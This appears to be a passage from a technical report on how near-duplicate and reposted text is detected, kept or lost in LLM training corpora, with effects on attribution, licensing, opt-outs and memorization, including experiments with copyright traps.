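and also required a value above 0.8. Checks like these improve precision but not recall. As the *Beam Model Technical Report* notes, some pairs above the threshold never become candidates, so no later check can find them.

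### Measured recall and false matches

The formula gives the chance of finding a pair with a given similarity, but not how similar real copies are. To estimate this for newspaper reprints, Metales and colleagues imitated the way client newspapers edit agency stories. They took 200 articles and removed the dateline, the agency credit, the first line and the last 30% of the text. Their detector, which uses 64 hashes, linked 92% of these edited reprints to the originals. The median similarity was 0.81. The detector compares only the first 2,000 characters, so cutting the end of a long article lowers the similarity less than it might if the detector compared the full text.

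The same choice weakens the detector when a newspaper puts its own opening above agency copy. The researchers tried counting an article as linked if either its first or its last 2,000 characters matched another article. This raised the share of linked articles from 18.9% to 20.0%. Some of the new links were real, but others came from boilerplate at the end of articles, such as credit-rating agencies' disclaimers.

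Removing shared boilerplate eliminated most of the false matches in the labelled sample, but it also broke seven of the 123 real links. That tradeoff might suit a corpus builder who wants to keep distinct articles better than one who wants to find every copy of a particular text.

The choice of text extractor can hurt duplicate detection more than the choice of threshold. Fröbe and colleagues compared 186,819 pairs of pages from two older web crawls. The pages in each pair declared the same canonical address, which is how a site marks several addresses as versions of one page. After extraction with Trafilatura, which Penedo and colleagues also used, 27% of the pairs shared no eight-word sequence. With the full text, including menus, the figure was less than 1%.

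Not all of these pairs were true near-duplicates, so 27% is not a miss rate. But the researchers also examined pairs whose similarity changed drastically after extraction and found that the extractor had made a mistake in most of them, often by selecting the wrong part of a page. Extraction can also help detection. In a hand-labelled sample, half of the real near-duplicates became exact matches after another extractor, Boilerpipe, stripped the surrounding text. Boilerpipe also produced some false matches, because it could leave different pages with the same fragment.

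### Excerpts inside other pages

A rule that flags texts at least half contained in another would find the forum excerpt, however long Carrow's article was. If the post is part of a long thread, the program has to compare each post separately or use a lower threshold.

*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes a corpus of Polish books and newspapers from before 1918 that still contained substantial overlap after whole-document deduplication. MinHash removed only 418 of 298,102 documents. The developers then sampled 2,944 documents for testing and found that in 180 of them, or about 6%, at least half of the text also occurred in the remaining training data. The corpus consists of old publications with many editions and reprints, so the rate on web forums could be quite different.

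A *suffix array* finds repeated passages directly. Lee and colleagues use it as follows:

1. Join all the documents into one very long text.
2. List every suffix, meaning the text from each position to the end, in alphabetical order. To save space, the list stores only the starting positions.
3. Compare each suffix with the next one in the list. If they begin with the same 50 tokens or more, the passage occurs at least twice.
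4. Delete the extra copies of the passage and leave the rest of each document in place.

For example, the suffixes of "banana" in alphabetical order are "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana". The repeated string "ana" begins two adjacent suffixes, "ana" and "anana". Sorting always groups suffixes that begin with the same passage, so the program can find repeated passages in one pass through the list.

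Lee and colleagues chose the 50-token minimum cautiously. Repeats of fewer than 10 tokens are common in ordinary language. The researchers found no false positives among the 25-token repeats they inspected, and they doubled that length for safety. Carrow's 300-word passage is roughly 400 tokens long, well above the minimum, so the rule finds it however much other text surrounds it.

After a program finds the repeated passage, it still has to choose which copy to keep. The program used for *GneissWeb* (2025), a corpus built from FineWeb, keeps the first copy it reads and deletes later ones. If it reads the forum page before Carrow's article, it will cut the 300 words from the article and leave them in the post without her name.

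Lee and colleagues warn that deletion can also remove the attribution itself, because attributions are often repeated across documents. If *Tideway* requires every reprint to carry the same long note about the author and the magazine, the note can become a duplicate passage. If a newspaper has heavily edited its reprint, the program might delete the note but keep the article.

### Scattered edits

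The 50-token rule requires an unbroken run, so a few well-placed changes can defeat it. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, made sets of ten fuzzy duplicates, each 100 tokens long, by replacing some tokens in a reference passage. They then measured the longest run that any two passages in a set had in common:

| Tokens replaced out of 100 | Longest shared run, random positions | Longest shared run, evenly spread |
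|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80 | 73 |
| 4 | 61 | 41 |
| 8 | 42 | 22 |
| 16 | 26 | 11 |

On average, it took four evenly spread replacements to escape detection, or about eight random ones. Shilov and colleagues wanted to make passages that survive deduplication, so that an author could plant them in a text and later test whether a model had trained on it. People who edit a quotation usually aren't trying to evade deduplication, and their changes may all fall in one sentence.

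The quoting reply (d) has only a few missing words and one changed spelling, so long runs probably remain intact. Breaking every run of 50 tokens in a 400-token passage takes at least eight changes. Suppose someone replaced eight evenly spaced words in the forum excerpt. Each replacement would destroy five of the 296 shared sequences, leaving 256, and the containment of the post would fall only from 60% to 52%. The suffix array search would miss the passage, but a count of short shared sequences would still show heavy copying.

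Scattered differences are also common in text that no person has edited. Lee and colleagues found that 23% of the documents that MinHash removed from C4 shared no 50-token run with any other document. Many near-duplicates in C4 were computer-generated pages that differed only in names, places or dates.

Counting shared sequences can produce false matches, because two long texts on the same subject can share many short phrases by chance. *FindMyText* (Olsen, Lison and colleagues, 2026) uses the positions of the matches to distinguish copying from coincidence. The program hashes overlapping word sequences and slides a window along the list of hashes. It keeps the smallest hash in each window as a *fingerprint*, together with its position in the text. An index then lists every document that contains a given fingerprint.

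If Carrow's passage starts at word 600 of her article and word 100 of the post, every fingerprint inside it is 500 words further along in the article than in the post. Cutting three words from the middle of the passage changes the distance after the cut by only three. Accidental matches aren't spaced this regularly. The program groups fingerprints that are close together and have nearly the same distance, and the score is the size of the largest group. This method can find the passage despite small edits and show where it appears in both documents.

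For each of three collections, Olsen and colleagues made 1,000 edited excerpts of about half a page and set them in unrelated text. They also made 1,000 false cases, which were whole documents that they had shuffled, paraphrased or padded until no long shared passage remained. The table shows how well each method told the excerpts from the false cases, measured by AUC:

| Method | Wikipedia | Research papers | Web pages |
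|---|---|---|---|
| MinHash | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.69 |
| Number of shared fingerprints | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.83 |
| Fingerprints in matching positions | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

MinHash scored below 0.5 on two collections because the false cases resembled their sources more than the real excerpts did. Olsen and colleagues designed the test to be difficult in this way, so the scores do not measure how often MinHash fails on ordinary web pages. The near-perfect scores also depend on a large gap between the two groups, and an excerpt of two or three sentences would fall in that gap.

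The method is fast enough for large collections. Indexing 171 million web pages took less than two hours on a computing cluster. A magazine could use the method to check whether a corpus contains one of its articles, but a corpus builder who wanted to remove duplicates would still have to decide what to delete.

### Copies in different parts of a corpus

Suffix arrays take a lot of processor time and space at the scale of a modern corpus. For C4, which is about 350 gigabytes, Lee and colleagues needed around 1,000 hours of processor time and 1.5 terabytes for the array. Developers of larger corpora usually split the text into parts, called *shards*, and build a separate array for each, so a program that works on one shard cannot find a copy in another. The *GneissWeb* developers split every FineWeb snapshot this way.

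*Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*, from a team at Tencent, calculates the effect. Suppose a passage has C copies, and each goes at random into one of N shards. Assume also that the program deletes every copy in a shard that contains two or more. A given copy survives only if the other C − 1 copies all go elsewhere, which has probability (1 − 1/N)^(C−1). The expected number of survivors is therefore

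g(C) = C × (1 − 1/N)^(C−1)

Carrow's 300-word passage has four identical copies, in the original and in (a) to (c). With 100 shards, each copy has a 97% chance of being the only one in its shard, and on average 3.88 of the four are kept. If a passage has 1,000 copies, on average only 0.04 are kept, so the passage will probably disappear from the corpus.

The result for common passages depends on the deletion rule. If the program keeps the first copy in each shard, as in *GneissWeb*, the number of surviving copies equals the number of shards that contain one, which is expected to be N × (1 − (1 − 1/N)^C). This is about 100 for the passage with 1,000 copies and 3.94 for Carrow's, which is almost the same as before. Under either rule, splitting the corpus protects passages that have only a few copies, which is likely to include a forum excerpt from an obscure magazine.

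The Tencent team replaced the suffix arrays with a count of repeated chunks across the whole corpus:

1. Split every document at paragraph breaks, line breaks and the ends of sentences. Join chunks of fewer than 32 characters to the next one.
2. Replace dates, prices and other numbers with a placeholder, for matching only.
3. Hash each chunk and count how often each hash occurs in the corpus. Machines can do this in parallel, because identical chunks have the same hash wherever they are stored.
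4. Calculate how many copies of each chunk to keep.
5. Go through the copies in order of document number and mark those beyond the limit.
6. Delete marked chunks only where a continuous stretch of them adds up to at least 100 characters, so that documents don't end up full of small holes.

For a chunk of L characters with C copies, the limit is

T(C, L) = 1 + (g(C) − 1) × α(L), rounded up, where α(L) = 1 − L/512, or 0 if L is above 512

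The formula for g(C) is the same as for random shards, but N is now just a setting that controls how many copies stay. The team used N = 100/3, which makes g(C) = C × 0.97^(C−1). For a sentence of 120 characters, α is 0.77. With four copies, the limit is four, so all of them stay. With 33 copies the limit is 10, and with 1,000 it is one. Chunks of 512 characters or more always keep only one copy.

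The method finds the repeated sentences in Carrow's forum excerpt but is designed to keep most of them. The team inspected samples of repeated text and found that very frequent chunks were mostly templates, advertisements and copyright notices. Chunks with only a few copies included ordinary paragraphs, quotations and reposts, which the team considered more likely to be worth keeping. This may be sensible for training a model, but it does little to help an author who wants the extra copies removed.

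Replacing numbers also makes "The route carried 40,000 passengers" and "The route carried 4,000 passengers" count as the same chunk. When the limit is too low to keep every copy, the document numbers determine whether the correct figure is kept.

The method misses repeats that begin or end in the middle of a chunk. If the forum member started copying halfway through a sentence, that fragment's hash would differ from the full sentence's. An edit likewise prevents a match for the chunk that contains it, but the neighbouring sentences still match, so the trimmed quotation (d) is easier to find than with a hash of the whole passage.

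The team tested the method on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. After MinHash reduced it from 6.28 trillion tokens to 1.01 trillion, sentence-level chunks that occurred only once made up 42.9% of the text. From what remained after MinHash, sharded suffix arrays removed 7% of the tokens, the new method removed 10%, and a rule that kept one copy of every chunk removed 21%. The methods also differ in what they count as a match, so sharding explains only part of the gap.

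### Abridged and reworded copies

Even honest reprints can have little wording in common. For *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale* (Silcock, D'Amico-Wong and colleagues, 2022), trained assistants grouped front-page articles from 973 American newspapers by their original source. The test pages came from 1930 and 1974. Pairs of articles from the same source had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.23 on five-word sequences, and 19% of the pairs shared no run of ten words. At that average similarity, the FineWeb setting would link about one pair in 9,000.

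Editors had shortened many of the stories, and the software that read the scanned pages had introduced spelling errors. Web text has fewer scanning errors, so its reprints are probably easier to find. But web reprints can be shortened too, which reduces Jaccard similarity in the same way.

Silcock and colleagues tried *embeddings*, vectors that represent texts. They trained a language model on pairs of articles to give copies similar vectors and other articles different ones. The program links any two articles whose vectors are close enough and then forms clusters. They compared the clusters with the assistants' groups using the adjusted Rand index, on which random grouping would score 0 and perfect agreement 100. MinHash scored 73.7 and the trained embeddings 91.5. A slower version, in which a second model read the most similar pairs side by side, scored 93.7.

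Without the training, the same model scored 70, slightly worse than MinHash, because its developers had built it to recognize similar meaning rather than copying. For example, two reporters who cover the same fire independently will write articles with similar meanings. The trained model also made errors, mostly on articles that shared a quotation, or on updated versions of a story, which the researchers did not count as copies.

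Embeddings are slower than hashing but still practical. The researchers processed 10 million articles in under 12 hours on one graphics processor, compared with less than four hours for MinHash. When they ran both methods on RealNews, the embeddings grouped 902,019 articles as copies, while hashing grouped only 81,994. In a sample of the groups that only the embeddings had found, 20% were false. Of the groups that only hashing had found, 44% were false.

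However, embeddings are poorly suited to detecting the forum excerpt. Silcock and colleagues' model reads at most the first 512 tokens of an article and averages them into one vector, so the vector would reflect the member's own words as well as Carrow's. In the Wikipedia test by Olsen and colleagues, a search with general-purpose embeddings had an AUC of 0.000 because it consistently ranked false cases above real excerpts.

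Short posts need different treatment because a few added words can change a large part of the text. Richard, Giordani and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking information manipulation*, developed a method for a French government agency that investigates foreign influence campaigns. The method labels a pair of posts as copy and paste if few letters differ. If more letters differ but the embeddings are close, it labels the pair as rewording when both posts are in the same language and as translation otherwise.

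The method found all three kinds in posts from accounts that Twitter had removed for promoting Venezuelan government narratives. It compares every pair of posts, which takes about 2.3 billion comparisons for 67,684 posts. Using it on a web corpus would first require a way to find likely matches with less computation.

### Rewrites by language models

Text matching can miss rewritten articles entirely. Metales and colleagues asked phi4, Llama 3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to rewrite the same 200 articles as a different newspaper would report them, keeping every fact, name and number. Their MinHash detector, which had linked 92% of the edited reprints, linked none of the three models' rewrites. The median similarity to the original was 0.04 for phi4 and 0.06 for the other two. The detector would almost certainly miss the blogger's version (e) of Carrow's article too.

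To find such copies, the researchers developed an *entity-novelty test*. A rewrite changes most of the words but keeps the names and numbers, whereas a reporter who investigates the same event independently will usually add some, such as another witness or a different estimate. A program extracts the set E of names, dates, amounts and quotations from the first 2,500 characters of each text. The novelty of a later report r compared with an earlier report o is

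N(r | o) = (items in E(r) that are not in E(o)) / (items in E(r))

The test flags the later report as a copy if its novelty is below 0.4. If the blogger's version contains ten such items and eight of them are also in Carrow's article, its novelty is 0.2, so the test flags it. If another journalist interviews the harbourmaster and six of the ten items in her article are new, its novelty is 0.6 and it passes.

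For comparison, two of the researchers labelled 250 pairs of real articles about apparently similar events without seeing the scores. They kept the 225 pairs on which they agreed, including 100 independent reports of the same event and 63 pairs that came from the same source. Against the 100 independent reports, the test separated the rewrites of the three models with an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99. The fixed threshold of 0.4 gave these results:

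| Later text | Flagged as a copy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite by phi4 | 91% |
| Rewrite by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% |
| Rewrite by Llama 3.2 | 81% |
| Rewrite by phi4 with invented details | 74% |
| Journalist's story from the same source | 17% |
| Independent report of the same event | 1% |

The instruction to keep every name and number made the rewrites easier to detect. When the researchers asked phi4 to add a few plausible invented details, the test missed more of its rewrites. The test also doesn't compare what texts say about the names in them, so a report that a minister confirmed something can match a report that she denied it if both contain the same names and numbers.

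Simpler methods did about as well on the same 100 independent reports. Comparing word frequencies, with more weight on rare words, gave an AUC of 0.98 for the phi4 rewrites, and the best embedding model reached 0.97. The entity test had a clearer advantage on a larger, automatically selected set of comparison articles. With the threshold set to flag 5% of those articles, the entity test caught 91% of the phi4 rewrites, while the embedding models caught 46% to 75%. The embedding models' scores for similarity to the original were nearly as high for independent reports of the same event as for the rewrites.

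To use the test on a training corpus, a program would first have to find a likely original for each page. It would also need publication dates to know which text came first, and corpora such as FineWeb lack them.

The low figure for journalists' stories comes from only 63 pairs, with a 95% confidence interval of 10% to 29%. Reporters who work from a press release or an agency story usually add names and figures of their own, so their articles resemble independent reporting on a test that counts new items. The entity test had an AUC of only 0.61 to 0.63 on these stories. Five-word Jaccard similarity did much better, at 0.90, because some journalists had left long passages of the source unchanged. The usual MinHash thresholds are too high to detect the same-source pairs, which all had a similarity below 0.2.

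## Copies and lost origins in audited training corpora

The developers of C4 had already removed repeated paragraphs from it when Lee and colleagues searched it in 2021. One 61-word sentence, a piece of filler about wedding designs, still occurred 61,036 times. The paragraph hashes presumably missed it because the text around it varied from page to page. Lee and colleagues also searched three other datasets. They looked for near-duplicate documents and for passages of at least 50 tokens that occur more than once:

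| Dataset | Contents | Near-duplicate documents | Tokens in repeated passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 365 million web pages | 3.0% | 7.2% |
| RealNews | 31 million news articles | 13.6% | 19.4% |
| LM1B | 30 million single sentences from news | 4.9% | 0.8% |
| Wiki-40B | 2.9 million Wikipedia pages | 0.4% | 2.8% |

The last figure for LM1B is low because 90% of its sentences are shorter than 50 tokens, so the search could not count them.

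RealNews has the most duplication, and its copies most resemble reposts. Many are the same article on several news sites. In one pair, both pages contain a Reuters story about motorcycles in Southeast Asia, but one begins with a photo caption, so the developers' hash of the first 100 characters did not match them. Content aggregators were especially common among the sites with the highest share of near-duplicates. The shipping news site gCaptain had 33,903 pages in the corpus, and 92% were near-duplicates. Other sites with high shares appear to be mobile or test versions of a publisher's own site, so some of the duplication is unrelated to reposting.

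Most groups of near-duplicates in C4 were small, and 1.8 million of them were pairs. But 280 groups had more than 5,000 pages each, and the largest had 250,933. Those 280 groups contained more than 1.6 million pages in total, compared with 3.6 million in all the pairs. On some sites every page was a near-duplicate, and the largest such site had 4,883 pages. Lee and colleagues found that these sites tended to be shops that describe many similar products with one template.

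Later audits also found that the biggest groups of duplicates are rarely articles. The eight largest in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* each cover hundreds of thousands of documents, and one example is an online shop's notice to customers with disabilities. Many pairs in that corpus were a single page crawled at slightly different addresses. Exact deduplication for *K2-V2* (2025), an openly documented model, removed about 17% of documents and left 40.2 billion. Among the near-duplicates, documents in the smallest groups differed only in formatting or a few words, while groups of 1,000 or more were mass replication. A reprint or a scraper's copy of a magazine article is more likely to be in a small group, but none of these audits counts how many small groups are reposts.

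### Altered copies in The Pile and SlimPajama

Shilov and colleagues counted fuzzy duplicates in The Pile, an 800-gigabyte corpus from 2020. The full version was no longer available because of copyright violations in some parts, so they used the remaining 80%. They worked in three steps:

1. Find every sequence of 100 tokens that occurs at least twice.
2. Sort the sequences with roughly 32 to 1,024 exact copies into 20 groups by number of copies, and draw 100 at random from each group.
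3. Compare each of these 2,000 sequences with the other repeated sequences, and count those that differ in only a few tokens.

Almost 15% of the sampled sequences had a fuzzy duplicate with one token replaced, and almost 30% had one with at most four tokens replaced. For 10% of the sequences, fuzzy duplicates with at most four replacements outnumbered exact copies.

The true numbers are higher, because the search ignored any altered version that occurred only once. It also compared tokens position by position, so if a forum member cuts one word from a quotation, as in reply (d), every later token shifts position and the search misses the passage. However, the sample contains only sequences with at least 32 exact copies, so the 30% figure may not apply to passages with three or four copies.

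Shilov and colleagues (2026) made a similar count in SlimPajama, a corpus of 627 billion tokens. Its developers had already removed near-duplicate documents, which cut the original text by about half. This time the researchers counted copies with insertions and deletions as well as replacements. They took 100 sequences with about 1,000 exact copies each, searched 5% of the corpus for altered versions, and scaled up the result. On average, each sequence had about 3,000 fuzzy duplicates within 10 edits and more than 20,000 within 50 edits.

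More than 700,000 sequences in SlimPajama have at least 1,000 exact copies. Removing passages that share a run of 50 tokens with the original sequence would still leave about 2,500 fuzzy duplicates within 20 edits and 6,000 within 30. These counts may be too high, because a real deduplication run would also remove copies that match each other. The remaining duplicates matter because a model can memorize a passage partly from altered copies.

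But these counts include a lot of text that nobody reposted. SlimPajama, for example, contains a series of Wikipedia articles about French communes that follow one template and differ mainly in the name and a few facts. A sequence with 1,000 exact copies is also a poor proxy for a passage like Carrow's, which has four.

*Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* gives the best count for passages with few copies. After near-duplicate documents were removed from FineWeb-Edu, sentence-level chunks that occurred two to four times made up 23.9% of the text, and chunks that occurred more than 20 times made up another 16.7%. The method treats all numbers as equal, so some of these matches are sentences that share a template but contain different numbers. The researchers did not report how many of the less frequent chunks were quotations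 or reposts.

### Which copy a corpus keeps

After a detector has linked several documents, the developer needs a rule for which one to keep. Datatrove, the software library released with FineWeb, chooses at random by default, according to *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a paper on a corpus of European Portuguese. In *Git History Is a Pangenome*, Chopra (2026) reports that a widely used script for source code keeps whichever file comes first in its input.

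*Wieszcz-XIX* keeps the longest copy, which is sensible for scanned books because a shorter copy may be missing pages. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) keeps the most recently crawled copy.

None of these rules takes authorship into account. Suppose a detector has linked Carrow's original page, the newspaper's reprint (a) and Marsh's page (b):

| Rule | Page that stays in the corpus |
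|---|---|
| Random | Each page has a one in three chance |
| First in the input | Depends on the order of the files |
| Longest | Marsh's page, if the extractor left in its 500 words of menus and advertisements |
| Most recently crawled | Whichever page the crawler visited last |

If a group contains one original and k − 1 copies, keeping one text at random preserves the original with probability 1/k. The copy chains in the CC-News survey have about three articles on average, so one in three is a realistic figure for news. In many of those chains, though, the original agency story may be missing from the corpus.

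The odds improve if the developer deduplicates each crawl snapshot separately, as FineWeb's developers did. If all three pages are in each of n snapshots and each choice is independent, the original survives at least once with probability

1 − (2/3)ⁿ

This chance is 87% for five snapshots and 98% for ten. But Marsh's page has the same chance, so after ten snapshots the corpus very probably contains both. It also contains ten copies of the article instead of one.

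*ManufactuBERT* (2025), which describes a language model for manufacturing, gives some idea of how much repetition remains in FineWeb after its original deduplication. The model's developers selected manufacturing texts from FineWeb and deduplicated them again, which removed about 80% of the documents. Some of these may have been independent articles, because the second pass also removed pages with similar meanings.

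Chopra used software instead of articles to measure how choosing a version arbitrarily affects corrections. He ran the first-in-input script on the full histories of 306 public code repositories, where each file has many versions that differ by a few lines. He had sorted the versions by hash, so the choice was effectively random with respect to time. The script kept the current version of only 40% to 52% of files. When he put the newest versions first, this rose to 94%, with almost no extra computation.

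Web corpus builders can't apply this fix directly, because a repository records when each version was written, but a crawl records only when the crawler visited. If the crawler reached Marsh's page a month after *Tideway* corrected the passenger figure, keeping the most recently crawled copy would preserve the uncorrected number.

The rule can also remove a large share of older pages. In the Japanese corpus, fewer than 40% of the pages crawled before February 2023 survived deduplication, and fewer than 20% of those from around 2020. Much of this loss is probably harmless, since a later crawl of the same page can replace an earlier one. But the rule can also remove an old article and keep a recent copy from another site.

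A rule for choosing among copies can use information about origin if the records contain it. The program that produced The Stack v2, a large collection of source code, ranks copies by licence, then by two measures of a repository's popularity, then by date. For articles, a developer could prefer the earliest publication date or a publisher known to employ the author, but most web corpora have no fields for either.

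### How a copy becomes the only record

If the randomly chosen copy is the reprint, the corpus contains Carrow's article only as "How an Island Lost Its Boat", and someone searching for it under its original title, "The Last Winter Ferry", will not find it. Its address is the newspaper's, and the extractor may have removed the credit to Carrow and *Tideway*. If the chosen copy is Marsh's page, the only name attached to the text is his, because the developer has deleted the two pages that credited Carrow.

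Developers usually keep little information about deleted pages. *xGen-small Technical Report* (2025) describes a pipeline that stores each document's address, crawl time, language and hash, along with the number of snapshots and domains in which its text appears. For Carrow's article, the domain count would be three. A researcher would learn that other copies existed, but would need their addresses to find out that one was on *Tideway*'s site. The pipeline also keeps several near-duplicates from each group so that developers can use different versions when repeating a text, which gives the original a better chance of surviving.

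*Fine PT-PT Web* stores a weight based on the size of each duplicate group, which developers can use to repeat documents that had many copies. It caps the weight for very large groups, because they are usually spam or boilerplate. If Marsh's page is the copy kept, *Tideway*'s page and the reprint increase its weight, and a model may train on his byline more often. The same software can also keep every duplicate and label it with its group, which would preserve all three addresses.

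Even when the right page survives, removing repeated passages can delete its credit. The repeated passages that Lee and colleagues list from C4 include part of an author's biography, which occurs five times, and a notice offering to assign proper credit for images, which occurs 48 times.

### Licences and provenance audits

Licence records are often missing or wrong even for whole datasets. In its 2023 audit, the Data Provenance Initiative traced more than 1,800 text datasets, mainly collections for fine-tuning, the training that follows pretraining. It reported that licence information on popular dataset-hosting sites had omission rates above 70% and error rates above 50%.

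*Don't Trust the Label* (2026) traced licences from datasets to the models trained on them and then to applications. Of the paths from models with a declared licence, 24.9% led to an application with none. Some models and applications also declared a licence although the material they came from had none. A tenth of the unlicensed datasets accounted for 89.5% of the cases where a model declared a licence but its dataset did not. A few popular datasets can therefore spread a licensing problem widely, and the study traced The Pile to 2,139 applications.

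A dataset's licence may be correct and still not cover the documents in it. Kandpal and colleagues point out that FineWeb and Dolma, another large web corpus, use a licence that applies only to the collection. The people who wrote the pages keep their copyright. Common Corpus, which consists of text described as open, does not retain full licence information for each document across all its sources.

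Kandpal and colleagues left some sources out of the Common Pile because of doubtful licences. These included YouTube Commons (a collection of video transcripts) and a Hacker News dataset on the hosting site Kaggle. To find openly licensed web pages, they searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for Creative Commons notices. This produced many false matches, such as pages where the notice covered an image but not the text. They then checked the 1,000 largest domains by hand and kept only those where all content was openly licensed.

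Checking domains by hand could catch a scraper like Marsh's, but is much less likely to catch one pasted passage on an otherwise legitimate site. The Common Pile includes questions and answers from Stack Exchange, a network of forums where all user posts have an open licence. If somebody pasted Carrow's 300 words into an answer there, the passage would enter the corpus under that licence, even though the poster had no right to grant it.

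The same problem affects code. *Stack Overflow* (2017), a study of the largest Stack Exchange forum, describes how the site's licence can conflict with the original licence of code that users paste. The site applies its own licence to everything users post, but some software licences require any derived work to use the same licence as the original. The study reports evidence of potentially improper reuse.

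### Opt-outs and copies on other sites

Kandpal and colleagues cite a sharp rise in the number of websites blocking AI crawlers from the middle of 2023. If *Tideway* also blocks them and the crawlers comply, its page disappears from the corpus, but the reprint and Marsh's page remain. The detector then links two pages instead of three, so if deduplication keeps one at random, the chance that it keeps Marsh's page rises from one in three to one in two. *Tideway*'s opt-out leaves the article in the corpus and makes it more likely to be credited to the wrong author.

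An opt-out for the article itself would have to apply to its text wherever it appears. This would require several things:

1. *Tideway* gives developers the text or its fingerprints. Otherwise they have nothing to compare with other pages, since the magazine has told their crawlers to stay away.
2. Somebody verifies that *Tideway* has the right to opt out. Marsh has a page with his byline on it and could register the article as his own.
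3. A program searches the whole corpus for passages from the article, including excerpts like the forum posts (c) and (d). The blogger's rewrite (e) would probably still escape.
4. The developer decides what to delete. A review that quotes two sentences may be lawful without permission, and the newspaper paid for its reprint, although that licence may not cover AI training.
5. The developer repeats the search for every new crawl.

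Deduplication cannot replace the third step. Chopra encountered a similar problem with SWE-bench, a benchmark that tests models on real software bugs. Developers want to keep the published fixes out of the training data so that models can't memorize the answers. Chopra searched the histories of the benchmark's 12 repositories and counted a file version as containing a fix if it had at least 90% of the fix's substantial new lines. A typical fix appeared in 18 later versions of the files it changed. Deduplication keeps at least one version from each group of duplicates, and that version may contain the fix, so Chopra recommends checking every version for fixes in addition to deduplicating.

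Copies of an article are harder to track down than versions of a file. Chopra knew which repository and files to search, while a copy of Carrow's passage could be on any forum. Timing is another limit. Kandpal and colleagues collected their text in late 2024 and acknowledge that owners may have changed their licences since. An opt-out that *Tideway* registers today could remove the article from the next version of a corpus, but developers may already have trained models on the current one.

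## Injection and retraining experiments on memorization

Counting the copies of a passage in a corpus cannot measure their effect on a model. If a model recites passages with many copies more often than passages with few, repetition may be the cause. But much of the most repeated text on the web comes from templates, which a model can continue fairly well without memorizing any particular page. People who repost an article may also pick its most memorable lines. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, note that it is hard to tell from studies of finished models whether a model memorized a sentence because it is simple or because it was repeated.

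Counts of natural duplicates can also be wrong, because a search for exact copies misses altered ones. A passage with 40 recorded copies might have 80. Shilov and colleagues argue that this distorts any study that relates memorization to these counts.

Researchers use two kinds of experiment to avoid these problems. In an *injection experiment*, they choose some passages, decide at random which ones to plant in the training data and how many times, and train the model. The passages with ten copies are then no simpler on average than those with none, so a consistent difference in memorization must come from the copies. In a *retraining experiment*, they train a model, find passages it can reproduce, delete those passages from the corpus, and train a second model from scratch. If the second model still reproduces a passage, it did not need the deleted text to do so. Injection gives better control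 over the number of copies, while retraining can use text that people put on the web.

### Early results

In 2021, Lee and colleagues trained models on C4 before and after deduplication. Deleting repeated passages cut verbatim memorization about tenfold, according to the summary in *Merlin* (2026), a paper on removing duplicates from the inputs of deployed models. That drop is the total effect of deduplicating a corpus full of templates and boilerplate, so it doesn't show how much a model would memorize from the four identical copies of Carrow's 300-word passage.

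In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues (2022) found that the share of training passages that models continued exactly when prompted grew log-linearly with the number of copies, so going from 10 copies to 100 added about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. They also tested models trained on Lee and colleagues' deduplicated data. Deduplication reduced memorization of passages that originally had up to about 100 copies, but not of passages that had more. They suspected that it had missed some copies of the most repeated passages.

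Most of this evidence relies on natural duplicates, so it has the weaknesses described above. The suspicion about leftover copies was still reasonable, and later experiments directly tested whether a model can memorize a passage from altered copies.

### Planted copies with altered words

These experiments grew out of *copyright traps*. Membership inference tests, which try to determine whether a model was trained on a given text, usually fail on ordinary documents. An author can make her work easier to detect by adding an invented sequence of words that exists nowhere else and repeating it many times. On a web page, she can hide the sequence from readers but leave it in the HTML for scrapers to collect. If a model later gives the sequence an unusually high probability, it was probably trained on her text.

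A trap of 100 tokens needs about 1,000 copies to work, and a deduplication program would easily find them. Shilov and colleagues therefore tried traps whose copies all differ slightly. In their 2024 experiment, they did the following:

1. They used the model Llama-2 7B to generate 200 sequences of 100 tokens each.
2. They planted 100 of the sequences in public-domain books, with ten copies of each sequence in one book, and left the other 100 out.
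3. They continued pretraining CroissantLLM, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, on the books, which contain 8.7 million tokens in total.
4. They divided CroissantLLM's loss on each sequence by Llama-2's loss on it. This corrects for the fact that some sequences are easy for any model to predict.
5. They calculated how well this ratio separated planted sequences from the others, measured by AUC.

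The AUC was 0.59 with a single copy and 0.90 with ten exact copies. With 4 of the 100 tokens replaced in each altered copy, it was 0.87, and with 32 replaced it was still 0.68. If models learned only from exact repetition, the AUC with altered copies would have stayed near 0.59.

If *Tideway* put a trap on its page, Marsh's scraper might copy it along with the article, so a positive test would not show which page the developer used. The forum member who pasted 300 visible words would probably not copy the trap.

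In the 2026 version, Shilov and colleagues extended the experiment to four other models with 1 to 3 billion parameters and introduced a way to compare altered copies with exact ones. They first measured the AUC for one exact copy, two exact copies, and so on. They then planted one exact copy and nine altered copies of each sequence, and looked up how many exact copies would have given the same AUC. If that number is ν and the total number of planted copies is n, the *exact duplicate equivalent* of one altered copy is

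ρ = (ν − 1) / (n − 1)

The formula subtracts 1 because each set includes one exact copy. A ρ of 1 means that an altered copy contributes as much as an exact one, and a ρ of 0 means that it contributes nothing. In one run with 10 tokens replaced, the ten copies had the same effect as 6.36 exact ones, so ρ was 5.36 / 9, or 0.60. These are the averages over five runs for GPT-Neo 1.3B:

| Tokens replaced out of 100 | AUC | ρ |
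|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.61 | 0 |

The other models gave similar results, with a low of 0.60 for Gemma-2B at 10 replacements. The often quoted figure of 0.8 applies only when about 5 tokens in 100 have changed. The reply (d) changes even less of Carrow's passage, so if the result holds for longer passages, the four identical copies and the trimmed quotation together have nearly the same effect as five exact copies.

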